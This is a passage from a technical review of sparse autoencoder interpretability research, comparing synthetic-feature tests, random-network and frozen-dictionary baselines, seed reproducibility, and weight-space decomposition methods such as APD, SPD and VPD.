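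Which design performs best depends on the details of the test. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on this benchmark's data and measured the average similarity between true and learned features. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored highest (0.64) and Matryoshka lowest (0.31). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, and the two teams used different training settings and scores. Still, a ranking that reverses between two tests on the same planted features is a poor guide to which design would work best on a language model, where the features are unknown.

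When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the features more variable, the learned directions improved, but the latents detected the features less accurately. Strong occurrences of a feature made its direction easier to find, while weak occurrences were hard to distinguish from interference.

### When the amount of data changes the feature

Under description length, the best hypothesis can also change as the dataset grows, because the length of the hypothesis is counted once, while each example adds to the length of the encoded data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that neural networks rely on change in the same way. They trained ordinary classifiers, not SAEs, on labeled images with planted features and examined which feature each network came to rely on.

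The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one setup, the digit's shape always predicted the label correctly, while its color matched the label in 75% of the images. Color is a simpler rule, but it leaves H(0.25) = 0.811 bits per label to send, while shape leaves none. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, color gives the shorter total description up to about 1,230 images, and shape does after that.

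Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it. They added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels while the network was still learning, so a rule that took more examples to learn counted as longer. This partly answers Goodman's worry about choosing a vocabulary, because the network's learning procedure sets the lengths. But it measures simplicity for that network, which may differ from simplicity for a person.

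As predicted, networks trained on few images relied on color and networks trained on many relied on shape. In a second setup, shape now gave the wrong answer in 15% of images and color by itself was useless, but a small pattern along one edge of each image showed how to read the color. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could get every label right. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns with enough data. Across many variations of the two setups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

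The feature with the shortest description is therefore a shortcut when it is easy to learn, predicts the label fairly well, and the dataset is too small for a better rule to save more bits than it takes to describe. More data removes that kind of shortcut, but it can also favor an elaborate cue that works only in the settings where the training images came from. In the second setup, shape is preferred at intermediate dataset sizes because it is simpler than the patterns, even though it predicts the labels less well.

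Color is still a natural feature in some sense. It varies in the data and the network uses it, so an interpretability method that reported it would be right about the network. Color is a bad feature only for someone who wants the classifier to work on digits of other colors, and Marty and colleagues' description length contains no term for that goal.

### What planted features can't settle

Planting features in the data guarantees that there are true features to find. Apart from the classifiers, every experiment here also builds each activation as a sum of fixed directions, so none can show whether a language model's activations have that form. Anthropic's 2024 notes leave open whether features are more than "a pragmatically useful abstraction".

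Researchers usually defend synthetic tests by arguing that failure is still informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that can't recover features when every assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model, and Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder still. Realistic correlations plausibly do make the task harder, but real activations also have far more dimensions, which makes it easier.

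In the test with 3,200 features, if all strengths were 1, an encoder that used the true directions and kept the 20 largest readouts would select only about seven active features. About 40 inactive features would have a readout above 1. In Gemma-2-2B, with the same ratio of features to dimensions and 160 active features, only about five inactive features would. Some of the failure on synthetic data may therefore come from packing so many features into 100 dimensions.

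Researchers also can't make the data resemble a language model when they don't know how many features the model has, how strongly the features are correlated, or how much they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that there may be "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include in the data.

Knowing the true features can expose mistakes that would pass for discoveries in a language model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes small networks that had to represent 20 features in 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. Yet when each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition. Because this was impossible for a fully trained network, the researchers looked for an error and found that they had stopped training too early.

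Synthetic activations also have no later layers that use them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rank claims about a feature, from the claim that it is present in the activations up to the claim that it explains what the network computes. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes. Even an SAE that recovered every planted direction would provide no such evidence, because the planted features don't affect any behavior.

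## Tests on language models: random baselines and repeated training

A real language model has no planted features to check a dictionary against. Researchers can instead compare the dictionary with a null model, which shows how well a dictionary can score when there is little or nothing to discover. They can also retrain the dictionary from a different random start and check whether the same latents reappear.

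### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They used five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model before any training
- a copy with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
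- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common

They then explained 100 latents from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The noise control scored close to chance. The random networks scored much higher, and in many settings about as high as the trained ones. The random networks' reconstruction figures were also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

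This also affects the argument from compression, because a random network's activations have a short, sparse and explainable code even though the network has learned nothing. Finding such a code for a trained network therefore doesn't show that training created the structure.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely a latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, so latents in later layers were less tied to single words, but it stayed low in the random networks. At layer 12 of a randomized Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent was active on the word "small" in unrelated sentences about dogs, software and sizes in inches. In the random networks, latents that covered a wider range of tokens tended to have worse explanations. Some latents in the trained model covered many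 different tokens and still had good explanations, but an average score doesn't show this.

The noise control is the only one of the five versions in which a word has no consistent vector, and its score collapses. A latent can apparently score well just by responding to one word. Such a latent is natural both in the data and to humans, because words are, but its score is no evidence that the network has learned to use it.

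### Where the sparse structure comes from

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply pass on sparse structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D contains their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output's code is exactly as sparse as the input's. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which this proof doesn't cover, but in a small example with three features in two dimensions, the sparse structure remained after those steps too.

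Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed normally distributed noise and sparse inputs through a small random network. SAEs could encode the outputs for noise almost as sparsely as the outputs for sparse inputs, although the noise itself was much harder to encode sparsely than the sparse inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

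Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported that auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well. This fits the Pythia results, where random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

The size of the dictionary may be part of the reason. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of its activations, which makes 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries could have one latent per token. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table for the vocabulary, which is easy to explain but reveals little about the network. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results for Pythia-160M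 hardly changed between 12,288 and 98,304 latents.

The other contrary result comes from models that predict chess moves. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that concepts in language are often rare, such as "serendipitous", but useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once), need not be. If they are right, sparse codes of text yield recognizable concepts partly because of how people write, and the method may do worse on data whose important features are common.

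According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others think the result is valid but partly due to the procedure for generating explanations. This is compatible with the paper's conclusion, which is about the scores and not about whether SAEs find anything in trained models.

### Random dictionaries on a real network

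Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In the *frozen decoder* baseline, each latent keeps its random initial decoder direction, and only the encoder learns. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, these directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values. In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's directions, which determine what activates each latent, stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder can still learn.

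Besides measuring reconstruction and explanations, they ran probing and causal editing tests. In probing, they find the latent that best separates texts with a known property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measure how accurately that latent alone predicts the property. In causal editing, they take a sentence about Paris and replace some of the latents' values with those for Tokyo. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages the edit's success at changing the chosen attribute and at preserving the others.

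The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

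According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The probing score is from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing. The editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

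Some of the gaps are also larger than they look, because a method can score well above zero without doing anything useful. Guessing scores 0.5 in probing, so the frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance, the soft-frozen decoder 72% and the frozen encoder 62%. In causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, since it would fail completely at one half of the task and succeed completely at the other. Relative to that baseline, the frozen decoder keeps only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage.

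For the same reason, causal editing is a weak test at the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues examined. The fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.512 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.533 at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, so they had hardly any advantage that a baseline could lack. Across all three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

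An SAE with entirely random directions came within 0.03 of a trained one at probing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. Probing tests whether latents are natural to humans, and a researcher who picks the best of so many will find some that pass. Causal editing comes closer to testing what the network uses, but an edit can change many latents at once, so it may succeed even if no single latent represents the attribute.

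### What a soft-frozen latent can still learn

Korznikov and colleagues regard the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly fixed random directions, since its latents are very unlikely to align with real features.

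The calculation rules out a close match between a latent and a feature, but not a partial one. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a feature's direction, perpendicular to r and also of length one. The latent can move to

v = 0.8r + 0.6f

If r and f are perpendicular unit vectors, the vector 0.8r + 0.6f has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the feature f is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent's cosine with f can therefore be about 30 times that of a random direction, and the same is true for any feature perpendicular to r.

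That falls short of recovering the feature. Adding f at full strength requires a latent strength of 1/0.6, or 1.67, which also adds 1.33 units of r that other latents have to cancel. The baseline is therefore somewhere between a random dictionary and a learned one, so its good editing score doesn't show that random directions are enough. The frozen decoder, which scored 0.554, is a better test of that.

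A stricter version of the experiment supports Korznikov and colleagues more strongly. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the alignment with a perpendicular feature to 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, while explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691. Editing evidently doesn't require latents that align closely with the features.

The two decoder baselines are also flawed as null models because their encoders are trained, and training can still determine which texts activate each latent. Explanation and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, and a latent with a random decoder direction may well have a meaningful activation pattern. The frozen encoder is the proper null model for these scores, and it had the lowest one-latent probing score and far fewer well-explained latents. So the explanation score separates learned activation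 patterns from random ones, but a high score doesn't validate the latent's direction, which is what researchers add or remove when they edit a network.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the frozen-baseline results. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

### Knockoffs for chance correlations

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested SAE latents with a statistical method for dealing with chance matches among many candidates. The method creates a "knockoff" of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the labels beyond what the real latents provide. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real latents and the knockoffs together. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its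 knockoff's weight.

If a latent has no connection of its own to the labels, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many latents above t are there by chance. The researcher picks the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t)

is at most the share of false discoveries they are willing to accept.

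Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, each labeled positive or negative. At an accepted share of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. Because the ratio had to stay below 10%, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the test only concerns sentiment. A latent for Korean text would fail it and could still be an excellent feature. Latents related to sentiment can also fail, since two latents that carry nearly the same information can each make the other look unnecessary.

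The 10% guarantee is also uncertain here. It requires knockoffs that match the latents' distribution, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, while a latent's activity is never negative and is often exactly zero. Even a perfect knockoff test would show only that a latent carries information about the labels. That makes the latent natural in the data, but a latent from a frozen-encoder SAE could also pass, and the network may not use that information.

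### Training the same dictionary twice

Besides using a null model to check whether the scores mean anything, researchers can repeat training to test whether there is one dictionary to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be broken into smaller parts). If the shortest description picked out a canonical set, SAEs that differ only in their random starting values should learn the same latents.

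In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

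By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Both figures are far above chance, since random directions in so many dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7, but they are also far below the 100% expected if training always found the same dictionary. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

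The explanations of the unshared latents scored lower on average, but some of these latents were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, yet its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Any single training run therefore seems to miss some features that are natural to humans. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

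Two latents can represent the same feature and still have a low cosine with each other. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE's error levels off early in training, while most decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. Suppose two latents from different runs each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature, and the rest of each direction comes from its own random start. Their cosine with each other is then only about 0.36, so they would not count as shared. Paulo and Belrose found that paired latents that didn't count as shared were usually unrelated in meaning, so this effect can't explain most of their result, but it could matter for SAEs with less training.

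*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents matched those in the reference under a strict rule. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Explanation scores didn't consistently improve with more data and sometimes got worse. A researcher who stopped training when the error and the explanations looked good would therefore have a dictionary whose latents mostly wouldn't reappear in another run.

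Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two dictionaries must converge as the data grows, but the proof assumes that the best possible dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. That assumption is the point in dispute, so the proof doesn't establish whether more data would be enough to make the dictionaries converge.

### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and didn't require the encoder directions to match.

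About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs ("stable"), and 10% reappeared in at most 5% ("unstable"). Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their explanations more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or the model's predictions. Removing stable latents had a much larger effect on both, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for each stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

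These results suggest that the loss determines the important part of the dictionary fairly well, but not the rest. More training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Together, the unstable latents filled a similar region of activation space in every run, and only the individual directions within it changed. The round cloud of points from the discussion of recovery theorems is an extreme case, because the data determine the plane but not the axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in one plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Real features packed into a small region may therefore be impossible to identify individually, even if an SAE finds the region.

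Stability also depends on the kind of SAE. An ordinary ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 explained almost the same share of the variance (0.856 and 0.862), but 0.6% of the ReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 5.3% of the TopK SAE's. Paulo and Belrose likewise found SAEs with an L1 penalty more reproducible than TopK SAEs. So better compression can come with less stable latents. The trade-off isn't strict, however, because when Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of many runs and trained them briefly, reconstruction was nearly as good as before.

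They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random parameters. Explanation scores could still be high, as Heap and colleagues had found, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Stability therefore reflects something about trained networks that explanation scores miss. This drop is the best evidence in these tests that SAEs pick up structure the network has learned, and not only structure in the text.

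A latent that reappears across training runs is not an accident of the random start, but it can still be wrong. In the synthetic experiments, absorption and hedging lowered the loss, so training would tend to produce the same gerrymandered latents in every run.

### Do matched latents have the same effect?

Two latents can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs, in which case removing one would not have the same effect as removing the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, recorded the change in the network's output, then did the same with its partner from another run. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

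Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. When the second SAE had frozen random decoder directions, no pairs passed. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore do well at probing and still fail to reproduce the effects of individual latents.

That control is easy to beat, though. At the layer of the edit, the relative error is at least 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions, so an error of a quarter requires a cosine of at least 0.87. Random directions will not reach this, and a soft-frozen latent with a cosine of 0.6 would fail too. The spread from 12% to 70% is more informative, because it shows that the reliability of a latent's effect in one setting is a poor guide to its reliability in another. Of the reproducibility tests, this one also comes closest to testing what the network uses, but it shows only that two latents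 have the same effect when removed, not that the network treats that effect as a unit.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Leask and colleagues tested the other two requirements for a canonical set. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. The error rises if the smaller SAE already represents a latent's information, because that information is then counted twice, and falls if the information is new.

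In their comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Different random seeds can't account for most of these latents, because earlier studies cited by Paulo and Belrose found that small L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents between seeds. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and each further increase in size, up to 12,288 latents, also produced new ones.

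Larger SAEs also contained latents that resembled several latents of a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that vary in color (red, green or blue) and shape (square, round or triangular). A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, with two active per object. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, with one active per object. Sparsity favors the nine combined latents, even though color and shape vary independently.

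Counting bits does not help here if each latent is coded separately. With every combination equally common, the six latents take 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits per shape, and the nine take 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53. The six take more bits because their codes don't use the fact that a shape can have only one color. If the code has one slot for color and another for shape, the six latents take 2 × log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits, the minimum possible. But to design that code, the researcher must already know that red, green and blue are mutually exclusive.

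To find out whether real latents are such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

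The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 6%, so the parts capture real structure. A stricter null model would also match how GPT-2's directions cluster, however. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein that isn't a combination of general parts.

Whether this makes "Einstein" less natural depends on what "natural" means. Einstein is a good human concept, and texts vary in whether they mention him. The network might also use the whole direction as a unit, for instance to recall a fact about relativity, even though that direction overlaps with those for Germany and science. The meta-SAE doesn't show whether it does, because it is also trained to find a sparse code and never runs the network. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, and they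 are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Features shared between models

Comparisons between different language models are more favorable. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across models, even though individual features vary from run to run. This agrees with the finding that GPT-2's unstable latents fill the same region each time. The models could agree because they learned the same natural features of the data. They would also agree to some extent if they processed similar text and only passed along its sparse structure, as random networks may do. The comparison therefore needs random networks as a baseline too.

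## Evidence from interventions and from the network's weights

A latent can reappear in every training run without playing any part in the network's computation. Many researchers therefore prefer to count a feature as right only if the network computes with it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls an explanation behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. SAE training tests neither kind of faithfulness, because its loss leaves out the rest of the network.

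### A network whose parts kept changing

A small network that does arithmetic shows how a short description of activations can miss the mechanism. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They found that it places each number a on several circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w. It then combines the two numbers using

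cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar identity for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

The vectors that represent the first number can be described with circles or with a lookup table. With five frequencies, the circles have ten coordinates, nearly all of them in use for every number, so at 7 bits each they take 70 bits per activation. The lookup table is a dictionary with one latent for each of the 113 numbers. It has an L0 of 1 and no error, and it takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits, per activation. It also needs 103 more directions than the circles. If each direction has 128 numbers of 8 bits, the extra directions take about 105,000 bits, which the shorter codes save after about 1,700 activations. There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so the lookup table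 has the shorter description even when the total includes the dictionary.

This dictionary correctly lists what varies in the data, and every latent has an obvious meaning, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. A joint code would shorten the description of the circles to 6.8 bits too, but it would have to include the rule that links the ten coordinates, which is part of what the researchers wanted to discover.

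Explanations of the mechanism also changed. The network has to multiply cosines, but the neurons that do it can only add their inputs and apply a ReLU. The first explanation treated this layer as a multiplier, because a check of every possible input showed that it behaved like one. A later proposal was that the neurons approximate two squares with straight pieces and subtract them, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Then Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the neurons approximate an integral. In simplified form, with φ running once around the circle, it is

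∫ ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The last factor is the score for answer c. A rectangle means little by itself, so these parts would fail the requirement of independent additivity, but they are the best account so far of what the neurons do.

### The strong feature hypothesis

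In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two claims about how networks represent features. The weak claim, which he considers well supported, is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions. The strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Much work on SAEs also assumes that people can understand each direction in isolation. If the strong claim and this assumption both hold, a long enough list of latents completely describes the network, and researchers could check its safety by going through the list.

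Smith doubts both. A program may contain a counter that records how many times a step has run. The counter has a simple job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a list of inputs on which it is active would be hard to interpret. A latent's role may also depend on context. In small Pythia models, Smith saw latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although many looked more specific in the passages that activated them most.

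He also draws on Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly but has no internal part that stands for that thing. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favored it, and in that case there may be no feature that represents the reason. Even an explicit feature can leave most of the network's computation unexplained. For example, finding a latent for Arabic text doesn't reveal whether the network recognizes the alphabet or the grammar.

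A property can also have effects that a single direction cannot produce. In a one-layer model like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent of strength z changes the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens by a factor of exp(kz), where k is fixed, so the ratio can only rise or only fall as z grows. But as the temperature in a weather report goes from freezing to scorching, "mild" first becomes more likely relative to "extreme" and then less likely. The network needs at least two latents to produce this rise and fall, and neither would mean "temperature", though temperature is a natural property both in the data and to humans.

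In the comments, one reader replied that networks have a reason to use directions, because if a network has to make a decision based on some property, the boundary between the two outcomes has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith answered that the question is empirical, and that the best evidence for directions is the many examples researchers have found. Another reader doubted that existing methods can distinguish a network that lacks a direction for some feature from one whose directions people can't interpret. Smith agreed that such tests are hard to design, but he thought that if the strong claim were true, a wide enough SAE should settle on one set of features. He knew of no evidence of this, even in toy models. Anthropic's "bounce" on synthetic data arguably is such evidence, although the researchers had put the directions into the data themselves. In language models, many latents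 appear in one training run and not the next, which is closer to what Smith would expect.

### Compressing the weights

If the parts need not be directions in activation space, another place to look for them is the network's parameters, also called weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting the weights into components and choosing the components by description length. A fact such as "the sky is blue" might involve neurons in several layers, but they expect a single set of weight changes to remove it. On inputs where the network doesn't use the fact, removing it should leave the output unchanged. They make three demands:

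1. The components must add up to the network's weights.
2. The network should need as few of them as possible for any given input.
3. Each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has low rank (the number of independent directions a matrix can output).

The three-spoke example shows why all three are necessary. Its weight matrix W has one column for each feature: w₁, w₂ and w₃. Keeping W whole gives a single component that every input uses, but that component has rank two. Splitting W into its two rows gives rank-one components, but features 2 and 3 each use both. Splitting W into columns gives three rank-one components, and each feature uses only its own. Standard matrix factorizations could not find these three components, because they return no more components than the matrix's rank, which is two.

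Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then trains the k components with the largest estimated effects to reproduce the output on their own. In a toy network with five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns of the weight matrix (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. In a second network, which computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function. It also did this when the neurons were spread over two layers, though more components mixed two functions. Apollo Research, where the team worked, says these results took a lot of tuning and suspects that the choice of k caused the mixing.

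*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the need to choose k. The method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. A penalty pushes every g toward 0, so a piece should keep a high importance only if the output depends on it.

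The random strengths also discourage feature splitting. If SPD replaced a piece with several narrower ones, those marked as unused would still be partly on, and their combined effect would spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting a step that leaves a two-dimensional activation unchanged. SPD had 20 pieces available for that step and used two, the fewest that can add up to it.

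SPD and APD gave different results for the output weights of the 100-function network. APD split them into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found 50 pieces that the network uses together, which amount to a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues were initially unsure which answer was right. They now believe SPD's, partly because it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly, and they attribute APD's to a bad choice of k. But SPD also produced roughly one piece per function when they set its penalty too high, although they could tell something was wrong because the error rose. If the parts found in a 50-neuron network depend this much on one setting, the parts of a language model will be harder to establish.

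### Parts of a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, tries random strengths for the unused pieces, as SPD does, but also searches for the strengths that damage the output most.

VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 needed per token. Running the model on only the needed pieces raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for "needed". The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training. Giving VPD eight times as many pieces barely changed how many it used. By contrast, the number of active latents grew with dictionary size in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The pieces were about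 as easy to interpret as latents from ordinary transcoders.

These savings are per token, and the full set of pieces is not clearly shorter to describe than the network. Each piece of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and each piece of any other matrix contains 3,840, so the 9,972 pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. The matrices they replace contain about 28 million, and describing them takes no extra bits to specify which pieces each token uses. A researcher who minimized total description length might therefore leave the network as it is. VPD instead minimizes how much of the network a person has to examine for each input. Its designers assume that networks are modular, with different parts at work on different inputs.

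A piece can have rank one without being natural. Suppose one piece detects Korean text and another detects HTTP requests, both write to the same output direction u, and no text contains both. Their sum, uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, also has rank one, and it can replace either piece on any input that needs one. The three requirements therefore allow this mixed piece. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a piece is needed. If the penalty were the frequency to the power 1.1, it would be 0.170 for a mixed piece needed on 20% of tokens, and 0.159 in total for two separate pieces needed on 10% each.

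That penalty would also reward splitting "legal text" into odd-numbered and even-numbered pages, but the weights partly prevent this. The two halves must add up to the original piece, and neither may affect the other's pages, which is possible only if the activations already distinguish odd pages from even ones. The weights don't constrain an SAE with enough latents in this way.

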